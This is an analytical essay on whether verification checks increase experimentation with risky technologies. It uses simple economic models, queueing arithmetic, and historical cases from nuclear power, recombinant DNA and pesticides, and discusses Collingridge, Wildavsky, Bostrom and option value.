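# Verification infrastructure and the amount of experimentation in fast-changing technologies

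## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Verification infrastructure consists of the shared tools, tests, standards and organisations that check a new technology for serious errors before any harm becomes permanent. Examples include crash-test laboratories, drug regulators and the automatic tests a software team runs on every code change. People usually defend such checks because they prevent accidents. Another argument is that reliable checks may lead inventors and firms to run more trials, because a failed trial is less likely to cause permanent harm.

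The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a recent version of this argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model of the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do), the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying the result can fall. They argue that if verification grows along with the power of AI systems, the forces that threaten collapse would instead drive "discovery, experimentation, and execution". This is a forecast from a model, and nobody has measured the effect it predicts. The reasoning depends little on AI in particular and would apply equally to vaccines or bridges.

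### The chain of steps

In one sentence, the claim is that where an error could do very large and permanent harm, a check that catches such errors in time leads people to run more experiments. An *experiment* is any trial of an untested design, product or use whose outcome is uncertain and informative, whether or not it happens in a laboratory. An *irreversible catastrophe* is a very large harm that nobody can undo once it has happened. The claim then breaks into four steps:

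1. Fear of permanent loss deters some trials.
2. A check removes most of that loss.
3. Some trials that were not worth the risk become worth it.
4. People run more trials.

A firm might design a boiler to run at twice the usual pressure but not build it, because an explosion would kill people and ruin the firm. Then a laboratory opens that tests new boilers by filling them with cold water at well above their working pressure. A weak seam would now leak water without killing anyone, so the firm builds its boiler and sends it in for testing.

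Every step in this story can fail. If an explosion would mostly hurt strangers who cannot sue, the firm had little reason to hold back in the first place, because its *borne share* was small. The borne share is the fraction of a catastrophe's cost that falls on the actor who ran the experiment. The laboratory might also miss bad seams, or charge so much that the design is still not worth trying. Whether it is worth trying depends on a formal condition that links these quantities. Or the firm might raise the pressure again, which is *risk compensation*, taking more risk because a safety measure has made the activity safer.

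### Gates, catch rates and false alarms

A *gate* is a check that an experiment or release must pass before it may go ahead. The boiler laboratory is a voluntary service, but it becomes a gate if a law forbids the sale of untested boilers. Both kinds of check add the option of testing, but a gate also removes the option of going ahead without passing. Much of the disagreement about the claim arises because one side is thinking of voluntary checks and the other of gates.

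Gates exist outside engineering too. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, describes how the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo on 27 October 1962, while a US warship was dropping depth charges around it. On the other three submarines in the group, a launch needed only the agreement of the captain and the political officer. B-59 was also carrying the commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, so the launch required his agreement as well, and he refused. This extra gate was there by luck, so it was not infrastructure in the sense used here, which requires the gate to be there every time.

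Two numbers describe how good a check is. The *catch rate* is the share of catastrophic errors that it detects in time, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless projects that it wrongly blocks. Suppose that 1,000 projects are checked and 10 of them contain a catastrophic error. With a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the check blocks 9 of the 10 dangerous projects and 99 of the 990 harmless ones, leaving 892 projects, one of them dangerous. The *residual risk*, the chance of catastrophe that remains after the check, is about 1 in 900 per project, down from 1 in 100. But the check has blocked 108 projects, 11 harmless ones for every dangerous one. For it to increase the number of experiments, the added safety must attract more than about 120 new proposals, because the check will block some of those too.

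Real catch rates are rarely known, but software gives some idea of how they vary. *Nidus* (2026) describes a system that rejects changes to an engineering project when they break its rules. Its builders deleted each of 49 elements from a practice project and recorded whether the checker objected. It rejected 32 of the deletions, or 65%. It caught every deletion of a component or a design element, 9 of 11 deleted requirements, and none of the 5 deleted connectors or 10 deleted proof obligations (conditions that the project has to satisfy). The builders later closed the gap for connectors, and they attributed the missed proof obligations to a missing setting in the practice project. These were planted deletions in the builders' own test, so they are only limited evidence about disasters. But they show that an average catch rate can hide kinds of error that are never caught. If no rule covers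 a kind of error, the catch rate for that kind is zero, and a single such gap can be enough to allow a catastrophe.

A check can raise false alarms and miss real bugs at the same time. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) reports that the developers had tested their software extensively and were surprised to find many of its bugs only when they wrote a formal specification, a mathematical description of what the program should do. Some of the violations the developers found existed only in the specification, while the code contained bugs that checking the specification could not reveal. They could find such mismatches systematically only once they compared records of the program's actual runs with the specification. *Miscomputation in software* (2017) cites a study that found errors in nine out of nine academic papers presenting a formal model.

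A check can also fail because it never properly ran. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from a check that runs but judges wrongly, and warns against rerunning a flaky check until it passes. If a check misses a given error by chance in one run out of ten, and a team reruns it until it passes, up to five runs in total, the error gets through 41% of the time instead of 10%.

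### Detecting, limiting, reversing, insuring

People use the word "safety" for at least four different ways of dealing with an error:

- *Detecting it before release.* A cook smells the milk before pouring it into the sauce.
- *Limiting its spread.* A fire door keeps a kitchen fire in the kitchen.
- *Reversing it afterwards.* A backup restores a file that someone deleted.
- *Insuring against it.* A policy pays for a new bicycle after a theft, and the thief keeps the old one.

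Reversal cannot protect against an irreversible catastrophe. Insurance changes who pays for harm but does not reduce it. Insurance may well increase the number of experiments, since it caps what a firm can lose, so anyone who only counts experiments could credit a check with an increase that insurance caused. Catalini and colleagues make this mistake easy, because their account of what becomes scarce when machines do most of the work puts reliable facts for checking results next to "liability underwriting", the ability to insure those results.

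Limiting how far a failure spreads is the most useful complement to detection because it allows more time to respond. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies have managed dangerous technologies, describes this approach in civilian nuclear power. Nuclear plants are too complex for engineers to calculate every path to an accident, so they build redundant layers into the equipment, procedures and training, which keep a failure in one layer from spreading. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. The 1986 Chernobyl accident involved a dangerous design, poorly trained operators and reckless operation. About 35 people died soon afterwards, and about 4,000 later deaths from cancer were projected.

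### What "more experimentation" means

The *amount of experimentation* has three parts: the number of trials people run, the boldness of those trials (how far they depart from what is known), and the number of different actors who run them. A check can increase one of these while reducing another.

In the boiler example, with invented figures, 20 small firms each try 2 cautious designs a year before any gate exists, which makes 40 trials. The government then requires a pressure test that needs an expensive rig, and only 5 firms can afford one. Once a firm owns the rig, testing another design costs almost nothing and a bad design no longer ruins anybody, so each of the 5 tries 12 designs a year, some of them strange. The number of trials rises from 40 to 60 and boldness rises too, but the number of actors falls by three quarters. Someone who counts designs can call the gate a success, and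 the owner of one of the 15 firms that closed can say it protects the *incumbents*, the firms already established in the market, without either getting the facts wrong.

### When the first error is the last

The strongest reason to check before trying is that some harms would leave nobody able to learn from them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He argues that people have always handled other dangers by trial and error, but that they cannot "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience" when the first bad outcome would also be the last. Ord agrees that such risks demand "foresight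 rather than trial and error", and he includes among them extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopia.

Bostrom's examples from physics partly show how to check for an error that must never happen even once. Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not test this safely, because the test itself might cause the disaster, so they had to rely on what they could learn without one. Later, people worried that particle accelerators might destroy the planet or worse. The reassuring argument is that cosmic rays have already collided many times in nature at far higher energy densities than any accelerator reaches. Bostrom finds this somewhat comforting, but notes that something other than energy density might matter, and that physicists build accelerators precisely because they do not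 know everything that will happen.

Steve Fuller, in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), disputes that technology can produce errors of this size. He argues that people are too weak to build a weapon that would annihilate humanity, and strong enough to recover from whatever mistakes occur in the normal advance of science. If he is right, the claim about checks loses its most dramatic application but still applies to ordinary errors. When a patient dies in a drug trial, the loss is permanent for the patient, but medicine survives and learns from it. A boiler explosion can put one firm out of business while the rest of the industry improves its boiler seams. Whether an error is irreversible therefore depends on whose loss is counted, and people can hold back from a trial because of a loss that society as a whole would survive.

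If Fuller is wrong, the claim matters a great deal. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom points out that on many theories of value even a small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay written from the side of progress, argues that a small chance of catastrophe can therefore outweigh everything good that a technology is likely to bring. This also weakens the case for political liberty, insofar as people value liberty because it speeds up progress. Good checks would ease the conflict between safety and progress but not remove it, because more trials also mean more chances for an error to slip through. In the example of the 1,000 projects, the gate cut the risk per project about ninefold, so if ten times as many projects then went ahead, the expected number of catastrophes would be higher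 than without the gate. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected from the other side that forgoing trials leaves existing dangers in place. The market also may not supply enough checking. Bostrom calls reductions in existential risk a global public good, which means that everybody benefits and each actor has reason to let somebody else pay.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people lack the foresight to control a technology early on, when "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the motor car, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have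 been easy to change the design and use of cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. On this account, people could find out about the harms only by using the technology, which is called *learning by doing*. Today everyone can see the harm, but so many other technologies depend on the car that changing it is slow and expensive.

A gate in 1908 could have tested a car's brakes and axles. Its catch rate for smog would have been zero, because people had neither the idea of testing for it nor the instruments. Collingridge gave up on prediction and recommended decisions where "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and corrected at little cost. Genus and Stirling also report his advice to keep several options open and to prefer technologies whose performance tolerates error. This is good advice for smog, but for an irreversible catastrophe it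 amounts to avoiding any design in which one could happen, which requires some of the foresight that Collingridge had ruled out.

Croy makes a related objection. Keeping a technology correctable costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without some estimate of how bad the mistakes will be. He thinks Collingridge exaggerated the ignorance. Prediction comes in degrees, and people could foresee much more about the electric car in 1990 than about the petrol car in 1908. Where they know very little, Croy recommends pursuing a varied set of designs and making sure that some of them are correctable. (*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* also denies that the dilemma is a true one.)

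The historical record supports Croy more than Collingridge, with one large exception. *Social Control of Technological Risks* separates the novelty of a technology from the novelty of the way it does harm. A new engine still emits familiar pollutants, so a regulator who understands those pollutants doesn't need to understand the engine. Even where people understood the risk, regulation often came late, because opponents of controls tended to win the early political fights. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up later. The article counts this as a success only if the delay causes no sudden environmental collapse or irreversible damage. The decades in which late correction worked are therefore weak evidence that it would work for sudden or irreversible harms. Checks on those harms have the best chance of working where the technology is new but the way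 it could do harm is already familiar.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The EA Forum's *Unprecedented risks*, following Ord, notes that existential risks are necessarily unprecedented. Every study of actual behaviour that bears on the claim therefore concerns smaller losses, and no data set can confirm that the results extend to the largest ones.

Formal models can show that the chain of steps is coherent and under which assumptions it reverses, but not which assumptions hold in a given industry. Controlled experiments can isolate cause and effect because the researcher decides who is protected against loss, but participants usually risk small sums for about an hour and have no firm at stake.

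The records of software teams cover many real decisions in a field where checks take little effort. But teams choose their own checks, so a capable team may both test more and release more without either causing the other. Most software errors are also reversible. Natural experiments in medical regulation involve stakes closer to those that matter. When a regulator changes the approval rules for some products and leaves others alone, researchers can compare what firms do next, with real money and patients involved. But they observe the effect of the whole rule, including its costs and delays, so separating the effect of added safety from the effect of less paperwork takes further assumptions.

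Evidence on market entry shows who runs the experiments, which a count of new products does not, but it doesn't show whether the firms that stayed out would have introduced something valuable or dangerous. Case histories, including those of AI laboratories in 2026, can follow a single decision closely enough to show that work stopped because a check was missing and resumed once the check existed. Because people write histories of memorable cases, these histories cannot show how often this happens. They also cannot show what would have happened if nobody had built the check.

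## When a check makes more experiments worth running, and when fewer

A check takes money and time, and it sometimes blocks a project that would have harmed nobody, but it also removes much of the chance of disaster. Whether it makes people more or less willing to experiment depends on only a few quantities, and a small model shows how they combine. The model is an original illustration with invented figures, so it can show the direction of each quantity's effect, but not the size of that effect in any real industry.

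### One firm and one project

A firm is deciding whether to run an experiment. With probability $p$ the experiment succeeds and brings the firm a gain of $G$, so the expected gain is $pG$. With probability $q$ it causes a catastrophe that does damage worth $L$ in total. The firm's borne share of that damage is $b$. Running the experiment costs $c$. A firm that goes by expected values runs it if

$$pG - bqL - c > 0.$$

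Then the government opens a testing laboratory and makes its approval compulsory. The laboratory has a catch rate of $s$ and a false-alarm rate of $f$, and it charges a fee $k$. Testing also takes time, during which rivals catch up, so only a fraction $d$ of the gain remains once the project starts. The firm now goes ahead if

$$d(1-f)pG - (1-s)bqL - c - k > 0.$$

Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that the check makes the project more attractive to the firm whenever

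$$sbqL > k + [1 - d(1-f)]pG.$$

The left-hand side is the expected loss that the firm avoids by using the check. The right-hand side is what the firm gives up in return, which is the fee plus the part of the gain lost to delay and false alarms.

The model makes two simplifications that matter. It assumes that the firm pays $c$ even if the laboratory rejects the project, as when a boiler must be built before it can be tested. If the laboratory could check the drawings instead, a rejection would cost the firm less. The model also assumes that the firm treats a 1% chance of losing $5 billion as equal to a certain loss of $50 million. A firm that would pay more than $50 million to avoid that risk, because the loss could bankrupt it, would value the check more.

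Suppose, in millions of dollars, that a project costs 10, has an expected gain of 30 and carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would do 5,000 in damage. The check costs 5, catches 95% of catastrophic errors, blocks 10% of harmless projects and reduces the gain by 5% through delay. If the firm bears all the damage ($b = 1$), the unchecked project is worth 30 − 50 − 10 = −30, so the firm drops it. With the check, the expected gain falls to 25.65 and the expected damage to 2.5, while the total cost rises to 15. The project is now worth 25.65 − 2.5 − 15 = 8.15, so the firm runs it, as the claim predicts.

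Reactor engineers in the early 1950s were in a similar position. In *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States handled five kinds of technological risk, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) report a fear that boiling water would make reactors unstable and hard to control. Engineers deliberately let the water boil in small experimental reactors and found that it did not. The Atomic Energy Commission and the industry then began to design boiling-water reactors alongside the pressurised kind. The small tests opened up this family of designs by showing that people had overestimated $q$, whereas the laboratory in the model leaves $q$ unchanged and catches most of the errors.

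### Who bears the loss

If the firm bears only a tenth of the damage, the unchecked project is worth 30 − 5 − 10 = 15 to it, so the firm runs it. The check lowers that value to 10.4, and the firm still goes ahead. For a weaker project with an expected gain of 17, the check lowers the value from 2 to about −0.7, so the firm no longer runs it.

For the project with a gain of 30, the check starts to help at a borne share of about 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.4, it makes the project more valuable to a firm that would have run it anyway. Above 0.4, it leads the firm to run a project it would otherwise have refused.

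It is also useful to ask how large the expected gain must be before a firm bothers with a project at all:

| Borne share | Smallest gain worth pursuing, no check | Smallest gain worth pursuing, compulsory check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 17.5 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 17.8 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 18.1 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 60 | 20.5 |

The hurdle for running an experiment depends mostly on who pays for a disaster when there is no check, but hardly at all on this when there is one. A check therefore lowers the hurdle for firms that would bear more than about 0.16 of the losses from their own disasters, and raises it for firms that would bear less. The net effect on an industry depends on how many projects lie between the hurdles with and without the check.

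All this assumes that the check is compulsory. If it is voluntary, a firm uses the laboratory only when doing so makes the project worth more to the firm, so in this model a voluntary check that everybody understands never reduces the number of experiments. But the firms that decline the check are the ones whose disasters harm other people. For the firm that bears a tenth of the damage, the project is worth 15 without the check and 10.4 with it. If nobody outside the firm gains from the experiment, the project's total value to everybody, including the firm, is −30 without the check and 8.15 with it.

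The gate removes the weaker project, which is worth −43 to everybody without the check and about −3 with it. Losing it is a benefit, unless other people would have learned something from it worth more than 3. A fall in the number of experiments therefore does not prove that a gate does harm.

The share of the damage a firm bears also tends to fall as the catastrophe grows, because a firm cannot pay out more than it owns. A firm with $500 million bears at most a tenth of a $5 billion disaster and a hundredth of a $50 billion one. Its expected loss is 5 in both cases, so the larger disaster deters it no more than the smaller one. The first step of the claim, that fear of permanent loss deters trials, is therefore weakest for a firm facing the largest catastrophes, unless its decision-makers would die in them.

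Early aviators risked death. *If a technology may introduce catastrophic risks, how do you develop it?*, an essay on the Progress Forum, describes how the Wright brothers tried to avoid the fate of Otto Lilienthal, who had broken his neck in a glider. They sometimes flew their glider like a kite while standing on the ground. When they went up themselves, they stayed low and flew over soft sand. They experimented like this for years before adding a motor. They took these precautions so they could keep trying long enough to learn something.

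Even a borne share of 1 doesn't deter an actor who doesn't know about the danger. The same essay describes early X-ray technicians who calibrated their machines with their bare hands, many of whom later needed amputations. The decision depends on the actor's own estimate of $q$. A firm that bears all the damage but puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% when it is really 1% behaves like a firm that knows the true chance but bears only a tenth of the damage. Bostrom suspects that people make this kind of mistake about existential risks, because they have never seen such a disaster and their collective fear probably doesn't match the size of the threat.

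### When a bad check is worse than none

Suppose the laboratory catches only half of the catastrophic errors, but everybody believes it catches 95%. The firm that bears all the damage expects the first project to be worth 8.15 and runs it. The project's true value is 25.65 − 25 − 15, or about −14. Without the laboratory, the firm would have dropped the project and lost nothing. The project is worth running only if the true catch rate is at least 79%.

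This false assurance does its harm among careful firms. A firm that bears only a tenth of the damage would have run the project anyway, so even the bad laboratory makes its neighbours safer by halving the chance of catastrophe. A careful firm would not have run the project without the check, so its chance of causing a catastrophe rises from zero to one in 200 with the bad laboratory, or one in 2,000 with the good one. The total risk over many trials depends on how many more trials people run.

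False assurance has happened in practice. Morone and Woodhouse report that US agencies discovered badly flawed and even fraudulent toxicology tests, and responded by routinely auditing independent testing laboratories. The model shows why someone other than a laboratory's customers may need to do the auditing. A firm that bears a tenth of the damage would lose only 2.25 if the catch rate fell from 95% to 50%, and would gain 2.85 if the false-alarm rate fell from 10% to zero. It would therefore rather pay a laboratory that misses half of all disasters and never holds up a harmless project than a stricter one. A firm that bears all the damage would lose 22.5 from the same fall in the catch rate, so it would prefer the stricter laboratory.

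Honest testers can also overstate what they know. In the 1970s some regulators and activists wanted to use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the estimated chances of many separate failures, to calculate how safe a nuclear reactor was in absolute terms. Other professionals objected that the method could find the weak points in a design but could not determine how likely an accident was. Morone and Woodhouse agree with the objectors. Similarly, a firm can know that one check is better than another without knowing the catch rate of either, but the decision whether to run a dangerous project depends on the catch rate itself.

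### Waiting for the reviewer

So far the delay has been a fixed number, but in practice it depends on how many other projects are waiting. The simplest model in queueing theory has projects arriving at random, a single reviewer, and review times that vary randomly around an average. If the reviewer can clear $\mu$ projects a month and $\lambda$ arrive, the average time from submission to verdict is

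$$\frac{1}{\mu - \lambda} \text{ months.}$$

If a reviewer can check 10 projects a month and receives 8, a verdict takes half a month on average. If the reviewer receives 9.5, it takes two months. The average time to a verdict quadruples when submissions rise by less than a fifth, although the reviewer still spends a tenth of a month on the average project. Projects arrive in random bunches, and a reviewer with almost no idle time takes very long to clear a bunch. On average, 4 projects are waiting or under review in the first case and 19 in the second. At 10 or more submissions a month, the queue grows without limit.

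Suppose a project's gain falls by 10% with each month of waiting. About 95% of the gain is left after half a month, the figure used above, and 81% after two months. For the firm that bears all the damage, the first project stops being worth running after a little over four months. The average wait reaches four months at 9.75 submissions.

A good check can make more projects worth submitting, but the extra submissions lengthen the queue, and the longer wait makes some of them not worth submitting. The reviewer's capacity also limits the number of experiments. If firms ran 30 experiments a month before the gate existed, a gate that can process 10 a month must cut the number by at least two thirds, however much firms value the added safety. The same limit applies to a software team whose changes wait for a colleague's review.

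Pesticide regulation in the 1980s ran into this limit. The law required manufacturers to prove safety, but according to Morone and Woodhouse, the Environmental Protection Agency had too few staff to examine more than a few dozen pesticide chemicals carefully each year. Most pesticides in use had been approved before the stricter rules took effect. For chemicals in general, the agency set priorities by production volume, exposure and resemblance to known carcinogens, and it exempted whole classes of less dangerous new chemicals from review. This reduces the number of chemicals to review, but Morone and Woodhouse concede that the criteria probably miss some dangers.

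Delay does further damage when the technology changes during the wait. If a firm revises its design every month, a verdict that takes half a month usually applies to the current version, while one that takes two months applies to a version the firm has already replaced twice. The firm can freeze the design while it waits, which slows its response to what it learns in the meantime. It can submit every revision, which lengthens the queue. Or it can release the new version under the old approval, but then nobody has checked the changes, and the real catch rate is lower than the official one.

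A method of checking can go out of date in the same way. Early nuclear regulators judged a reactor largely by whether its containment building could withstand the worst credible accident. As reactors grew larger, regulators stopped assuming, from about 1966, that the building could contain a meltdown. They turned to preventing meltdowns, for example with better emergency cooling. A regulator who still checked only the building would have approved the larger reactors on a false premise.

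### Wildavsky's objection

Wildavsky's complaint went further than fees and queues. He argued that demanding safety before a trial can leave people less safe than they would have been with the trial and its accidents. *Searching for Safety* (1988) is his book on the subject, but the main steps already stand in a letter to *American Scientist* that he wrote after the accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*:

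1. People learn by making errors and correcting them.
2. Safety is one of the things they learn in this way. First models are rarely reliable, and they improve as experience brings their faults to light.
3. Nobody can prove in advance that a new thing will do no harm, because the harms that might occur are endless and somebody would have to rule out each of them.
4. A rule against trials without such proof is therefore a rule against almost anything new.
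5. With fewer trials there are fewer errors to learn from, and existing dangers remain uncorrected.
6. The rule therefore makes people less safe.

He adds that the steam engine would never have survived such a test.

The Delaney Clause, a US law on food additives, comes close to the rule in the fourth step. It prohibits adding any carcinogen to food, in any quantity and whatever the benefits. As instruments improved, chemists could find traces of questionable chemicals in virtually all food, and Morone and Woodhouse report that regulators have rarely applied the clause. In the model's terms, better detection drove the false-alarm rate towards 1. When the rate reaches 1, no expected gain is large enough to make a project worth submitting.

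The fifth step is easy to overlook, because nobody can name the people whom a forgone trial would have saved. For example, chlorine in drinking water reacts to form chloroform, a weak carcinogen. *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky, puts the resulting deaths at about 0.01 a year per 100,000 people, or probably zero if very small doses are harmless. The article's table of American death rates lists 26.7 deaths per 100,000 from typhoid fever in 1900–04 and almost none from 1950 on. Typhoid spreads largely through dirty water, and chlorination was one of several measures that ended it. A gate that blocked every trace of a carcinogen would have kept chlorine out of the water and left people with more typhoid.

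The Wildavskys contrast two strategies. *Anticipation* means preventing harm before it occurs. It works only if people know what the harm will be, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. *Resilience* means recovering from harm and learning from it. It requires less foresight but large general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and organisation, that people can use on problems nobody predicted. Money spent on anticipating one danger can't be spent on recovering from another. The Wildavskys cite the longer, healthier lives of people in rich countries as evidence that general resources protect people. This is weak support for doing without checks, since rich countries also have many of them.

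Wildavsky also thinks that cautious officials count the same fear twice. A risk assessment already weighs each outcome by how bad it is, which the model does by multiplying $q$ by $L$. An official who then adds a margin "to be conservative" is being more cautious than the figures justify. This is a good point when the figures are sound, but when $q$ is little more than a guess, an extra margin may be a reasonable allowance for the chance that the guess is too low.

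According to *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Reason's review of the book, Wildavsky concludes that the modern state's pursuit of safety makes life more hazardous as well as more expensive. But he is arguing against a gate that demands proof. The third and fourth steps of his argument do not apply to a laboratory that misses 5% of catastrophic errors and blocks 10% of harmless projects. The firm that bears all the damage runs no trial, and so learns nothing, until such a laboratory opens. A good check therefore allows the errors and corrections Wildavsky wanted when fear is what prevents trials, but his argument applies in full when a legal demand for proof prevents them.

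### Errors that people can survive

In his first step, Wildavsky assumes that somebody is left to learn from the error. Morone and Woodhouse make this assumption explicit in their two conditions for trial and error to work well. The effects of an error must be bearable, and understandable information about it must arrive soon after the trial. Bostrom's existential risks completely fail the first condition. DDT failed the second, since persuasive evidence of its harmful effects took about 25 years to accumulate.

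Wildavsky accepted some of this. The letter describes the choice as a matter of balance, and recommends guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and leaving the rest to resilience. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that where the slightest error could spread through a system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky also agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but holds that resilience is usually better. He therefore disagrees with Bostrom mostly about how many technologies could cause such a disaster.

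For projects that could cause a catastrophe, a check alone is enough only if it catches almost every catastrophic error. Suppose the damage in the first project is a thousand times larger, at $5 trillion, and the decision-maker counts all of it. The project is then worth running only if the check misses no more than about 2 in 10,000 catastrophic errors.

The alternative is to limit the damage. If containment cuts the damage in the original project from 5,000 to 500, the project is worth 15 to a firm that bears all the damage, even without a laboratory. The project would be worth the same to a firm that bore only a tenth of the 5,000, but other people would then suffer the other nine tenths, which containment prevents.

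The core of Morone and Woodhouse's reply is that experiments can continue even when errors could be catastrophic or the results of a trial arrive too late. In the first case, they advise people to protect themselves against the consequences before proceeding by trial and error. In the second, they suggest trying several alternatives at once, as the Manhattan Project did with methods of enriching uranium.

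Research on recombinant DNA, in which biologists splice genetic material from one organism into another, allows a comparison of the two positions. In the mid-1970s people feared that this research might start new epidemics. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) prohibited six classes of experiment and allowed the others only under containment. This included both physical barriers and biological containment, which meant using organisms that were very unlikely to establish themselves outside the laboratory if they escaped. Scientists then tested worst cases, beginning with the strain of bacteria that most such experiments used. As the tests and ordinary experience proved reassuring, the NIH relaxed the rules step by step and eventually dropped all the prohibitions and most of the containment requirements. By 1988 researchers had run thousands of these experiments without any known harm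 to health.

Wildavsky is right about an important part of this history. If the NIH had demanded proof that no spliced organism could ever cause an epidemic, nobody could have provided it. Much of the knowledge that ended the fear came from running experiments. He could add that the precautions turned out to be largely unnecessary, but nobody knew this in 1975, and containment allowed people to find out at a tolerable risk. The episode fits the advice to protect first and then experiment, not a simple choice between trials and safety. It is not evidence that containment led to more experiments, because there was no comparable country or field without the rules.

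Morone and Woodhouse acknowledge that it was also an easy case, since the hazard was unusually simple to contain and to test. Nuclear regulators started from the same idea but tightened their rules over the years. They could not learn much even by deliberately melting down a full-size reactor, because a meltdown can take many courses and each test would show only one. Damage to the ozone layer or the climate cannot be contained, and only limited testing is practical. The remaining choices are to limit the activity, forbid it, or rely on theory about what will happen.

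### The conditions for more experiments

For the first project, with the firm bearing all the damage, the model gives a limit for each quantity when the others keep their values. The figures are specific to this example, but other projects have limits of the same kind:

- **The loss that the firm expects to bear** ($bqL$) must lie between 20 and 213. Below 20 the firm runs the project without a check, and above 213 even a 95% catch rate leaves too much danger.
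- **The catch rate** must be at least 79%, and the firm must have good grounds for believing it. Otherwise the check creates experiments that should not happen.
- **The false-alarm rate** must stay below about 39%.
- **The fee** must stay below about 13.
- **The delay** must leave at least 65% of the gain. This requires a reviewer whose capacity stays clearly above the number of submissions, and a verdict that arrives while the design is still current.

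The calculation leaves out two more conditions. Testers have to know what kind of harm to look for, and somebody has to survive the errors that testing misses. The model also contains only a single decision, so it doesn't address how long it is worth waiting to learn more before trying.

A check can stay well within every one of these limits and still leave the project not worth running. With a catch rate of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 20%, a fee of 7 and a tenth of the gain lost to delay, the project is worth −0.4, so the firm does not run it.

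## How models treat irreversible harm and late news

A firm that turns down a project today can still run it next year, when it may know more. Whether it should wait depends on when the news arrives and whether people get it from a study, from using the technology themselves, or from watching someone else use it.

### The option value of waiting

Suppose a region is considering stocking its lakes with a new species of fish. The fish would bring in 10 million dollars a year from fishing. There is a 30% chance that they would also eat the eggs of the native fish, which would cost the region 25 million dollars a year. Only the next two years count, and nobody can remove the fish after stocking. At the end of the first year, a study will show whether they eat the eggs.

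Stocking at once is worth 10 − 0.3 × 25 = 2.5 million a year on average, or 5 million over the two years. If the region waits, it earns nothing in the first year and stocks the lakes in the second only if the study clears the fish. That has a 70% chance and brings in 10 million, so waiting is worth 7 million. The region should wait, even though stocking at once has a positive expected value and nothing in the calculation makes the region averse to risk. With a yearly benefit $b$, a yearly damage $d$ and a chance of harm $\mu$, waiting is better when

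$$(1-\mu)b > 2(b-\mu d),$$

which here means any chance of harm above 25%.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published this argument in 1974, as did Claude Henry, and Decamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve trace the whole literature on irreversible investment back to them. Economists have since used "option value" for two quantities, and *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) compares them. Environmental economists usually mean the value of the coming information to somebody who has already decided to wait. For the lakes this is 4.5 million, because waiting is worth 7 million with the study and 2.5 million without it. Investment theorists mean the value of being able to postpone the decision. For the lakes this is 2 million, because waiting for the study is worth 7 million and deciding now is worth 5 million.

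Waiting is worthwhile only if new information will arrive. Without the study, the region would give up a year of income and know no more than before. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, also states that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

Waiting also loses its value if the region can reverse the decision by removing the fish after a year. Stocking at once is then worth 2.5 million in the first year and 7 million in the second, because the region removes the fish if the study shows they are harmful. The total is 9.5 million, compared with 7 million for waiting. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* similarly finds that uncertainty does not affect when firms invest if they can reverse the investment. But removing the fish doesn't bring back the eggs they ate in the first year, so even a decision that can be reversed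 may cause permanent harm. The option to withdraw is worthless if the catastrophe happens before the region can use it.

Economists have debated how far the result extends beyond simple yes-or-no decisions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it holds more widely than they had generally recognised. But the result fails for decision-makers with a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning those who strongly prefer to keep their consumption even over time.

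In this example, the study is the check, and its timing determines whether it increases or reduces stocking. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not a result in the papers. If the study reported before the first season, there would be a 70% chance that the region would stock the lakes immediately instead of waiting for a later report. With no study planned, the region would stock them immediately. A promised check can therefore reduce the number of trials until it arrives. If the region can remove the fish, it stocks the lakes immediately whether or not a study is pending, so a quick study can only reduce first-year stocking.

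### Letting others go first

Often nobody can do the study, so the news comes from using the technology. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, use aircraft batteries as an example. Lithium-ion batteries are lighter than older nickel-cadmium ones, but after people suspected them of causing fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium for its A350.

In this model, several firms each divide their effort between an old machine with a known running cost and a new one with an unknown failure rate. The new machine breaks down at random, often if its design is bad and rarely or never if it is good. The design is the same for every firm, and all firms see each other's breakdowns. They all become more optimistic about the new machine after a period without breakdowns, and less optimistic after a breakdown.

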